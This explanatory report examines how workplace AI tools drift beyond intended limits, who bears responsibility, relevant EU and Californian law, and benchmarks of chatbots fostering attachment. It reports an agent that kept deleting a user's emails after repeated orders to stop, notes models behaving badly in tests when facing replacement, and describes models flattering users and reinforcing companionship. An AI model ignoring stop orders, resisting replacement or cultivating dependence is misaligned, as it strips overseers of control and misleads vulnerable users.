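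The agent started deleting emails. At 6:00 pm Yue asked it from her phone what was going on. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then repeated the order in capital letters, but it carried on. She finally ran to the computer it was working on. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

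When asked how it had happened, Yue called it a "rookie mistake". *AI doesn’t think like a human* (2026) quotes her reply, in which she said she "got overconfident" because the workflow had worked on the toy inbox for weeks. Its success on unimportant email led her to trust it with important email, so she gave the agent access to the real inbox.

Her reasoning was sensible up to a point. An agent that made mistakes on 1% of toy emails would have only about a 5% chance of handling 300 without a mistake (0.99^300), so if hers had done that, its true error rate was probably lower. But that calculation applies only to more email of the same kind, in an inbox of about the same size. Testing on the toy inbox could not show what happens when the agent runs out of room. NASA officials made a similar inference when they declared the shuttle "operational" after four flights.

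Yue did this because she trusted the agent to get things right, and nothing she wrote suggests that she was fond of it. She also seems to have been fairly careful. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had first gone through its files and deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find. Affection would be a better explanation if the agent had mishandled the toy inbox and she had still given it the real one.

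*AI doesn't think like a human* finds some anthropomorphism in the story because Yue pleaded with the agent in ordinary English instead of typing a command such as "/stop". That is weak evidence, because people give OpenClaw its other instructions in ordinary English too. The same column quotes Joshua Woodruff, who runs MassiveScale.AI, saying that the agent "earned trust" and then "got promoted" to sensitive data. He says security teams watch for this pattern in human employees. The comparison is useful, but this kind of trust doesn't require anthropomorphism, since someone can come to trust a ladder in much the same way, by standing on the low rungs before climbing to the top.

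The accident also involved only one person's inbox and lasted minutes, so it isn't a case of organisational drift. Drift could have followed if the agent had worked properly. A manager who reports that her agent has run her email for months gives her colleagues a reason to skip the trial, and they are unlikely to ask how big her inbox is.

### Convenience and pressure

Busyness may be enough to explain most drift of use. Vaughan's research supports this, though pressure worked less directly at NASA than the usual story suggests. Congress funded the shuttle on the understanding that it would largely pay for itself, so it had to fly often. Vaughan found that engineers could not stop flights to investigate a hunch as long as their figures indicated that the boosters were safe. She did not find that managers knowingly traded safety for the schedule. Similarly, nobody at the insurer has to tell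 handlers to skim if each has 60 letters to send by five o'clock.

Pressure to use AI is different from convenience, and can lead workers to use it even when it doesn't save them time. In *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, Hale (2026) reported in November that workers feel this pressure even when AI slows them down, and that employees are lying about how much it has helped them.

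The lying also matters for surveys about unapproved AI use. If workers exaggerate how much AI helps them, researchers can't take "it saves me time" at face value as a reason for using a forbidden tool, especially since it is the most respectable reason to give. Few people would tell a researcher that they gave an agent the customer database because they were fond of the agent, and some wouldn't realise that this was why. Researchers would do better to ask how much people like a tool and, separately, what they let it do.

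Even then, simply comparing workers who like their assistant with those who don't could mislead. Suppose there are 100 workers in each group, and 80 of those who like it find it very useful, compared with 20 of the others. Whether or not they like it, half of the workers who find it very useful give it access to extra files, as do a tenth of the rest. That makes 42 of the fond workers and 18 of the others. Fond workers are more than twice as likely to cross the limit, but in this example the gap comes entirely from how useful they find the assistant, and affection has no effect.

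The explanations do make different predictions, at least in their pure forms:

| Explanation | When people should widen a tool's use | If an equally good approved tool arrives | After a serious mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | When the approved way is slow | They switch if switching is easy | They cut back if mistakes cost them time |
| Pressure from managers | Near deadlines, or when managers reward AI use | They use whichever tool satisfies the manager | They keep using it and may hide the mistake |
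| Earned trust | After a run of successes | They test the new tool before relying on it | They take access away |
| Affection | As they grow fond of it, even in quiet weeks | They keep the old tool at some cost | They excuse it and leave its access alone |

Workers will often have several of these motives at once. The last column is probably the most informative, because trust and affection lead to different behaviour only after a tool fails. Pressure could also make people leave a tool's access unchanged after a mistake, so a researcher would need to look at weeks without a deadline.

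An employer already holds some of the necessary data. Its systems may record who gave a tool new access and when, and its calendar shows when the deadlines fell. It would also need a record of the tool's mistakes and a short questionnaire, completed before the access changed, about how much people liked the tool. It would also help to record what managers call the tool, given that some companies checked ALEX-3's work less closely.

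An employer could test the effect of affection more directly by moving workers from OpenClaw to an approved alternative. It would transfer each worker's tasks, passwords and settings, but not the file that defines the old agent's "soul". If only convenience mattered, most people would switch without complaint. If some kept the old agent running on a personal laptop instead, the employer could check whether they were the ones who had said they liked it.

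## Who is responsible when use moves beyond the intended limits?

Suppose the payroll team leader gives the AI tool Pip access to the salary files in a busy month and never takes it back. In the spring, a new clerk asks Pip to email the rota to all the staff, and Pip attaches a table of everyone's pay. When people complain, the vendor points out that it sold a scheduling tool. The employer says that nobody approved the access, and the team leader says that Pip had never let her down before.

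### Cause, blame and liability

All three could be right, because they are talking about different kinds of responsibility. Causal responsibility is about what contributed to the leak. The vendor's software attached the wrong file, the IT department gave team leaders rights they didn't need, the team leader opened the files to Pip, and the new clerk didn't check the email.

Moral responsibility is narrower, because people deserve blame only if they could have known better and acted otherwise. The new clerk helped cause the leak, but she had no reason to think that a scheduler had access to salaries. Legal responsibility depends on rules that courts and regulators can enforce, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. An employer may have to compensate people for an employee's mistake even if no manager was careless.

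How responsible people feel is separate from how responsible they are. The new clerk may lose sleep over the leak, while the vendor's executives never hear of it. Nobody can hold Pip to account, because it has no money to pay and no job to lose. Freire and colleagues call such systems "agentic tools", a term that allows for autonomous action without assuming moral responsibility. People don't always separate autonomy from moral responsibility. Managers at companies with AI on the organisation chart assigned more of the responsibility to ALEX-3 when they were told it was an employee.

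### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person can end up protecting an automated system in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that person had little control over it, and the technology keeps its reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in an important tank, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were relying on misleading readings in a badly designed control room. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite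 weeks of trouble with the pipe that started the accident.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and the car's own safety features were off while that software was driving. But the press soon turned its attention to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

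Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the operators couldn't see that anything was wrong, and that investigators had months to find the software error before the story became public. She writes about how people perceive blame and leaves legal liability aside. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens.

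The new payroll clerk fits Elish's description well. The team leader doesn't, because she had complete control over the permission and used it. Summer Yue is somewhere in between, since she took the blame for a failure that was partly the software's.

A user's fondness for an AI tool probably makes it easier to blame the user. A clerk who named the scheduler and told it about her week is easy to portray as foolish, and that makes a better story than a mistake in administrator rights. Writers have used Weizenbaum's secretary as an example of gullibility for half a century, though she broke no rule. The ALEX-3 result concerns how managers saw their own share of the responsibility, so it doesn't contradict this, though it seems to. A worker could feel less responsible because an AI "colleague" did the job and still get most of the blame from other people.

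### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider, usually the vendor, develops an AI system or pays someone else to, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority.

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider has written about it, including the instructions and technical documentation as well as "promotional or sales materials and statements" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A vendor can therefore widen the intended purpose through its advertising. If Pip's website called it "the colleague you can tell anything", the vendor would struggle to argue that clerks who confided in it were misusing it.

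Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Confiding in an office assistant must qualify by now. In August 2024, *Don't Fall in Love With Your Robot*, advice to employers from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, already repeated OpenAI's warning that users might become emotionally attached to ChatGPT's new voice mode. Giving a scheduling tool the salary files is also foreseeable, even without affection, because it saves time.

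The Act mainly requires vendors of high-risk systems to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse. It doesn't make vendors liable for all such misuse. High-risk systems include many that employers use to hire, promote, dismiss or monitor people, or to allocate work according to their behaviour or personal traits, but not ordinary schedulers.

A deployer of a high-risk AI system must follow the provider's instructions for using it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* adds that the deployer must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on those workers, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. Another article of the AI Act calls for providers to help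 overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This provision covers trust and reliance, but none of these duties mentions affection.

The clerks have no duties of their own here while they use Pip under their employer's authority. This is less clear if one of them runs her own agent on a personal laptop to do her job. The Act exempts purely personal, non-professional activity from deployers' duties, but planning a company's overtime is professional work. If she also isn't acting under her employer's authority, she might be the deployer herself.

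### When a deployer becomes a provider

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on a provider's duties when it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk.

Pip's use could become high-risk in small steps. The clerks have already told it about a colleague's absences. If the team leader now asks Pip to give the best-paid shifts to the most reliable people, it will be allocating work according to how individuals behave, which is one of the high-risk uses. The furniture company might then have to manage the system's risks, document how it works and get it through a formal assessment, although it didn't write the software.

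The rule might apply to drift of use, but it fits badly. It covers a deployer that "modifies" a purpose, which suggests a decision, and drift happens without one. It is also unclear whether a habit in the payroll office counts as something the company did. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published in June 2026 by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on how responsibility passes from one company to another.

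When the deployer becomes the provider of a system, the original vendor stops being its provider. The vendor still has to help, for instance by explaining the system's known limitations, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system. This seems fair to a vendor that sold a plain scheduler, but less fair to the clerks' employer if the vendor worked hard to make the clerks feel they could ask Pip for anything.

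### What applies in December 2026

The rules on high-risk systems are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July, after delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities had made it harder for companies to comply. These are the dates that matter most for workplaces, from the law firm Cooley and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*:

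| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulative AI and on inferring workers' emotions | 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployers' duties and the rule on changed purpose, for high-risk uses such as employment | 2 December 2027 |
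| The same rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

If Pip leaked the salaries this month, the furniture company would therefore have no duties under the rules on deployers or on changed purposes, whatever it had been using Pip for. EU data protection law would still apply, and the company would probably have to report the leak.

Some of the rules already in force are less relevant than they sound. The Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A courteous manner falls far short of that, but a companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty about leaving might qualify if it led them to harm themselves or someone else. The ban on inferring emotions could prevent an employer from using AI to detect signs of attachment in workers' voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

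The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI doesn't help much either, because ELIZA's users and Snackbot's customers already knew that. For employers, DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* highlights a different duty, to label deepfakes and some AI-generated publications.

The amended rule on AI literacy still requires employers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Cooley, however, describes the weaker rule as though the job had passed to governments.

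### Product liability after 9 December

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's introduction, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. So a vendor can't always escape liability by showing that its terms forbade what the user did.

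The directive would do little about the payroll leak, though. Only individuals can claim under it, so the furniture company couldn't use it to recover its costs from the vendor. It covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes, so embarrassment about a salary wouldn't count.

Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. A worker who became seriously depressed after months of depending on an assistant could therefore try to claim compensation. She would have to show that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused her illness, although judges can ease this burden of proof in technically complex cases. They can also reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault.

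### California's law on companion chatbots

California passed a law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), in October 2025. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives humanlike responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must also say that it isn't one. Operators have extra duties towards minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

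The law excludes bots "used only for" purposes including customer service, a business's operations and technical assistance. According to a California State Assembly summary, an earlier draft excluded only customer service bots, so legislators later widened the exclusion to cover more business tools.

It isn't clear whether an excluded tool stays excluded when a worker uses it as a companion. If "used only" refers to what people do with the bot, a clerk who confides in Pip every evening may have ended the exclusion. If it refers to the purpose for which the company supplies the bot, the exclusion still applies. Lawyers writing on Mondaq warn that the definition may cover ordinary virtual assistants, and they italicize "only". According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, once a chatbot falls outside the exclusions, its purpose doesn't determine whether it is a companion.

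Even without the exclusion, the law would cover Pip only if it also met the definition. A scheduler that forgets each conversation probably wouldn't, but one that has a warm manner and remembers personal details, such as a user's divorce, could. New York's law is slightly narrower, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, because it also refers to a chatbot's ability to remember users or start conversations unprompted. Many workplace agents now do both.

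A test based on the company's purpose would be easier to apply, because otherwise one lonely clerk could change a product's legal status without the vendor or the employer knowing. But it would leave her with less protection than a Replika user who does the same thing. The practical difference may be small, since a vendor can build a crisis protocol into an office assistant whether or not the law requires it. If Pip did count as a companion, the employer might be an operator too, because the law defines an operator as whoever makes the platform available to users. None of these duties would have kept Pip out of the salary files, because the law covers emotional harm, not access to company data.

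### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known case about a companion chatbot ended without a verdict. Moen (2026) traces it through court records in *ai chatbot lawsuits*. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, alleging that the app had caused her 14-year-old son's death.

The defendants argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech ruled out all her claims and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it.

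That distinction matters for affection because a missing age check is clearly part of a product's design, while it is much harder to say whether a chatbot's loving manner is a design feature or a form of expression. A trial might have clarified this, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this case and several others. Garcia's side permanently dropped the suit on 15 October. The court record doesn't give the terms.

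Three days earlier, Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy protection. Dupré reports that the company is looking for a buyer under court supervision (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). A company may be legally responsible for later claims but have little money left to pay them.

By Moen's count, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of 25 October 2026. More rulings may follow, as *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general brought against the company on 14 October. But Garcia's case was about a child using a consumer app at home. An adult who has read her employer's rules and gives an office assistant too much access would have much more trouble blaming the vendor.

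### What employers answer for

Employers in many countries are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. In 2014 an internal auditor with a grudge against the British supermarket chain Morrisons leaked the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Morrisons was not liable. The court considered it highly relevant that he had acted for personal reasons and not on the company's business.

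This is one of the few areas of law where it could matter whether a worker acted out of affection or convenience. The team leader opened the salary files so that Pip could plan overtime, which was company business even if she was also fond of Pip. A clerk who told a chatbot about a colleague's illness for comfort would have a more personal motive, so her employer would have a better chance of avoiding liability for what she did. The employer could still be liable for its own failings, such as leaving access open for months.

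An employer also can't easily blame the tool. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his journey. When he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that blaming the tool is a poor defence.

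### The vendor who designs for warmth

Vendors choose how their tools talk, can see how thousands of customers respond, and may earn more if people enjoy using the product. A clerk sees only the friendly version and can't compare it with a colder one. Vendors also have good reason to know the risks. The strength of users' attachment to GPT-4o surprised OpenAI, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them less accurate. If a company picks a warm manner because it sells, it seems unfair to leave the clerk with all the consequences.

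This argument is strongest when applied to the tool's own output. If training for warmth makes Pip give a miserable clerk the wrong overtime rate, the mistake is in the product, since the clerk only asked a question. The same applies if Pip promises to be with her forever.

The argument is weaker when people act out of fondness for the tool. Blaming the vendor for the salary leak would require showing that the team leader would not have given an equally useful but curt scheduler access to the files. No experiment has shown anything like that. Horstmann and colleagues found no sign that people who liked a robot more took longer to switch it off, and Team Agent's friendliness irritated some of the people it was meant to win over. The vendor could also fairly say that it never knew the salary folder existed.

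### The deployer who sets access and supervision

The employer is easier to hold responsible, because its responsibility hardly depends on why the team leader opened the files. The company gave her the power to do it and didn't check afterwards. It also set the workload that made the shortcut attractive and benefited from the hours she saved. If it had also put Pip on the organisation chart, it would have helped create the impression that Pip was a colleague.

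Employers have some reasonable objections to being held responsible. A vendor can change an assistant's manner overnight, and a small company may accept the default settings. An employer also can't easily know who is attached to a tool. Fisher Phillips tells managers to watch for signs such as workers who name an AI, call it a friend or defend it against criticism. But most of these behaviors break no rule, and a worker who defends an assistant may be right about it. An employer that acted on these signs could end up disciplining people for their feelings.

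Most of these objections are much weaker if employers are responsible for access and supervision, and not for what their staff feel. The furniture company didn't need to know that the clerks liked Pip in order to notice that a scheduler could read the salary files.

### The adult who knew the rule

A bank clerk who approves a bad loan for a friend is responsible for it, however much she likes him. Employers have rules about conflicts of interest because affection influences judgement, and they expect adults to cope with that. By the same reasoning, a team leader who knew that salary data was off limits is to blame for giving Pip access to it, even if Pip was charming. Blake Lemoine understood Google's confidentiality policy, chose to break it and explained his reasons in public, so it would be condescending to treat him as a victim of LaMDA's charm.

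The comparison with a friend is imperfect, since no company designed the friend to be likeable. That might reduce the team leader's blame slightly, but people often resist charming salesmen and advertisements. Whether she really knew the rule matters more. If everyone in the office ignored it and managers saw this but did nothing, she could reasonably have thought that it no longer applied. This is often the case when use has drifted for a long time. A person in a mental health crisis also deserves more leniency than one who wanted to save a few hours.

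She is only partly to blame, even if she knew the rule. She opened the files for one busy month, but she didn't design the software that attaches the wrong table, and she wasn't the only one responsible for noticing that the access was still open in the spring.

### Sharing responsibility

Saying that everyone is partly responsible can result in no one taking responsibility. Elish refers to what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding any one person to account when many people contribute to a failure. If a vendor, an employer and a worker each accept a third of the blame, each may wait for the others to act.

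Responsibility is easier to divide if each party answers for what it controlled. The vendor would answer for the tool's character, errors and default permissions. The employer would answer for the access it allowed and for checking how people used it. The worker would answer for limits she knowingly crossed. The shares needn't be equal. In the payroll leak, the employer's share seems largest because it could have prevented the harm whatever the others did.

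The people whose salaries leaked shouldn't have to wait while the others argue. They could claim from the employer, which could then try to recover some of the cost from the vendor if the software was faulty. The revised Product Liability Directive already takes a similar approach for the harms it covers, letting an injured person claim the full amount from any of the companies liable for the same damage.

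This approach is useful when the evidence on affection is so thin, because nobody has to prove that the team leader was fond of Pip to decide that the permission should have expired. Her feelings would matter mainly if someone blamed the vendor for making Pip too likeable, or if the employer argued that she acted for purely personal reasons.

### Does anyone owe anything to the model?

Vendors can also set limits on how people treat their models. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, and it took effect on 12 November. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), the ban applies only in extreme cases. It does not cover a worker who swears at Claude after a bad afternoon. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that what happens to them matters for their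 own sake.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that he later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous". He thinks models will become very hard to control if companies teach them in training that their welfare matters.

His argument is about training, but the ban applies to users. A vendor could forbid cruelty without teaching its models anything about their own welfare, although models trained later may well read about the ban. His worry has some basis, since Anthropic itself has said that some models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, but that doesn't show that concern for their welfare was the cause. Anthropic's position has the advantage that the ban may prevent something terrible if models can suffer, while only stopping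 a few people from being cruel to software if they can't.

The ban on extreme cruelty might have another drawback at work if it leads people to think their assistant has feelings. Some people in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment left a robot on after it objected to being switched off. Employers need staff who are willing to correct, restrict or replace an assistant. No study has tested whether the ban makes them less willing.

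Even if models matter morally, that doesn't mean they can be blamed for anything. People have duties towards babies and animals but don't hold them responsible for what they do. The team leader could be right to treat Pip kindly and still be responsible for giving it the salary files.

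## What keeps a well-liked tool within its limits?

Pip could not have emailed everyone's pay in the spring if the team leader's permission had expired at the end of the busy month. An expiry date would have worked whether or not anyone liked Pip. Vendors and employers can also change how a tool talks, what workers know about it and how the organisation supervises it. Researchers have tested changes to how tools talk much more than the other measures, although such changes probably would not have protected the salary files.

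### Measuring a tool's manner

A vendor can use training, standing instructions or activation capping to keep an assistant friendly without encouraging a relationship, but it then needs a way to check whether this has worked. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built a test from Reddit posts about ChatGPT. They chose 53 detailed accounts of companionship with an AI and listed what the users did, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote 368 messages that showed 31 of these behaviours.

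Another AI model labels each reply. Companionship-reinforcing replies flatter the user, express humanlike feelings, try to prolong the conversation or present the AI as better than people. Boundary-maintaining replies direct the user to other people or to professionals, mention the limits of software, or decline to take on a human role. A reply can do both. When a user wrote that the AI was the only one who truly understood them, Gemma-3 replied that this "really brightens my day", while Phi-4 mentioned professional counsellors. Claude welcomed the thanks and then encouraged the user to nurture connections with other people.

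All the models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. In a later version with newer models, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2026) also concluded that models set fewer boundaries when users are more vulnerable. The scores on Hugging Face's *AI-Companionship Leaderboard* suggest that this depends on the model. Higher scores mean more reinforcement:

| Model | Messages about the relationship | Messages about the user's troubles | Average of all four categories |
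|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 91.4 | 96.4 | 95.2 |
| o4-mini | 86.0 | 76.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.9 | 85.7 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 91.7 | 75.9 |
| o3-mini | 84.9 | 53.6 | 74.6 |
| Phi-4 | 74.2 | 35.7 | 59.5 |

Claude fits the conclusion well, but o3-mini and Phi-4 reinforced companionship least when users described their troubles.

Firmer boundaries can make a tool less popular. Kaffee and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini set stronger boundaries than o4-mini and that users criticised it as "colder". The two models have almost the same average score on the leaderboard, so users may have disliked a change in tone that these scores don't measure.

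### Longer conversations and newer models

*INTIMA* scores one reply to one message, but people grow fond of a tool over many messages. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 play four users in conversations of up to 12 turns. Each user began with something ordinary, such as homework or a short story, then increasingly treated the AI as human, became attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. In a control version, the user did none of these.

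The researchers tested eight models that were free to consumers in April 2026. They scored each reply from 0, for maintaining a boundary, to 3, for actively reinforcing the relationship. Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older version of Grok. Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, which suggests that vendors' training choices affect these scores and that vendors could reduce the problem.

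Claude Sonnet 4 was also the main judge, which could have favoured Claude, but the second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models almost identically. *CoMPASS* is less reliable on the size of the differences. The highest average was 7.1 times the lowest according to one judge and 2.4 times according to the other, and the judges disagreed on 10 of 24 comparisons between a type of pressure and the control. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour that covers models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also found that changing the judge hardly affected the ranking. An employer could reasonably use such tests to choose between models, but not to certify that one is safe.

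*CoMPASS* also separates attachment from dependence, which studies of real conversations rarely do. According to the main judge, all eight models gave more emotionally bonding replies when the simulated user expressed attachment. The test itself produces some of this increase, because the user in the control version offers no affection for the model to return.

Confiding in a model can also affect its later answers. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave four models matching messages after different conversations. The replies varied with the amount of personal disclosure beforehand, particularly in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view. Most of the differences were still detectable, though smaller, after the user had spent four turns back on impersonal topics. This qualifies Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a model's character depends mostly on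 the latest message. A clerk who has been confiding in Pip might do well to start a new chat before asking for the rota, although this would help less if the software remembers the old one.

Newer models don't improve on every test. On *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures chatbot behaviour linked to users' delusions, GPT-5.4 scored about 25 points better than GPT-4o for relationship behaviours. But it had the highest failure rate, 58%, on *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test in which relationships with AI caused the most failures. GPT-5.5 failed 21.7% of the prompts and Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3%. Neither test measures whether workers give a likeable assistant access it shouldn't have.

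### Toning it down

A vendor that makes a very warm assistant slightly less warm could end up with more attached users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), AI that sought a relationship with users increased their attachment, most strongly when it did so moderately.

People in the same study were also fairly comfortable sharing personal information whatever the AI's manner. Self-disclosure averaged 68 across versions, compared with 42 to 50 for other signs of attachment. A cooler Pip would probably still have been told about the colleague's divorce, so the employer would still need to decide where such chats go and who can read them.

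Vendors could also look for humanlike language directly. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) list 17 behaviours to look for, and they hope the list will help to automate detection. To compile it, two researchers hand-labelled 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public collection, along with replies that older OpenAI models gave to 100 prompts designed to bring out humanlike language. The behaviours fall into five groups: simulating inner experience, acting as a social partner, claiming autonomy, presenting an identity and expressing emotion.

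The categories of humanlike behaviour are too broad to use for warnings. "I see" counts as a reference to having a body, "I apologize for the confusion" as social etiquette, and even "As an AI language model, I cannot" as a claim of autonomy. Disclaimers often appeared alongside humanlike wording in the same conversations. A detector based on the whole list would flag many polite replies, so a vendor would have to pick out the few behaviours that matter, such as the tool saying it misses the user.

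Removing a single humanlike cue may have little effect. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which changing "the system" to "I" did not make people anthropomorphise a system more overall. If the same is true of office assistants, banning the word "I" would make their replies more awkward to read without making them seem much less human.

### Limiting what the tool can reach

Qadri and colleagues propose giving agents such as Team Agent their own kind of permissions instead of a human colleague's, marking the agents' actions, and making those actions easy to undo. Document software is designed for editors who can explain their changes and will notice a mistake. When Team Agent made a chain of bad edits, people had no easy way to isolate or undo them.

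The researchers did not test these proposals, but some users they interviewed found that one strict limit made the agent less helpful. The developers had prevented it from using private chats when it answered in a group. One user compared it with a good project manager, who uses what people tell her privately without repeating it. But people also worried about the agent sharing too much, for instance by repeating in a chat of 1,500 people something it had learned in a chat of 20. An employer that wants the agent to use discretion has to accept some risk of leaks.

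A simpler limit would be to have Pip's salary permission expire after a month unless someone outside the payroll team renewed it. Pip would then lose access to the files by default, whether the team had left the permission in place out of fondness, convenience or forgetfulness. But renewals would interrupt people at busy times, and a reviewer with a long list of requests might approve them all without looking. An employer could test whether expiry dates reduce drift in use by giving some teams expiring permissions and others permanent ones.

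### Letting a tool earn more freedom

Qadri and colleagues also recommend starting an agent with little freedom and adding more as it proves reliable. One participant suggested letting it act only on request at first, and unprompted later. Some teams did something like this informally, but nobody compared them with teams that gave the agent full freedom from the start.

The approach works less well for AI than for people. One participant pointed out that the agent did some things very well and others very badly, an unusual combination in a human colleague. A good record with rotas is therefore weak evidence of how Pip will handle salaries, just as the agent's behavior in Summer Yue's toy inbox was weak evidence of how it would behave in her real one. The employer would have to grant freedom separately for each task, and probably test again when the vendor changes the model.

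Rare mistakes are also hard to rule out. To be reasonably sure that Pip sends the wrong attachment less than once in every 1,000 emails, an employer would have to check about 3,000 emails and find no mistakes. It would take less work to protect the salary files by not giving Pip access to them.

Fondness could also distort the record of a tool's errors. The payroll clerks excused Pip's double booking because it was "having a bad week" and did not report it, so their error log would make Pip look more dependable than it was. A manager with no fondness for Pip could then extend its access based on that log. Where possible, software should record errors so that the log doesn't depend on people who like the tool.

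### Rules for the team and an owner for the agent

One of Team Agent's users proposed a code of conduct for agents, with rules for the whole organisation and room for each team's own culture. Qadri and colleagues support this and suggest that teams also agree on which actions only people may take and which spaces the agent may not enter. A code would at least give a team a limit to refer to when someone wants to make an exception.

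A written code of rules could be difficult to draft. One participant thought only a manager should give people feedback on their behaviour, while another, who was a manager, thought the agent could usefully point out bad behaviour when no colleague dared to. No team in the study tried a written code, so it isn't clear whether people would follow one for longer than they follow other workplace rules.

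Someone also needs to be responsible for what an agent does. One participant compared Team Agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. Qadri and colleagues call for a clear chain of responsibility. Naming a human owner, as ClickUp does, could provide one. Wiles and colleagues also favour naming an owner, but their experiment did not test whether doing so improves supervision.

A named owner could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who is blamed for an agent but can't restrict it. The owner therefore needs the power to remove the agent's access. The most obvious owner may also be the person who likes the agent most. At the furniture company, that would probably be the team leader, who gave Pip the salary files, so someone else should review Pip's permissions.

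The best-tested organisational measure is the modest step of not presenting AI as an employee. Only one experiment supports it, and in that experiment the employee label weakened checking only at companies that already had AI on an organisation chart.

Qadri and colleagues also want teams to agree to an agent before it is deployed. But people who felt they had a say were more patient with Team Agent's failures, so a team that chose its agent may need more outside checking than one that didn't.

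### Do reminders help?

Lawmakers have favoured notices that a chatbot isn't human. According to Freire and colleagues, New York requires operators of AI companions to give one at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours during continued use. California requires recurring notices for minors.

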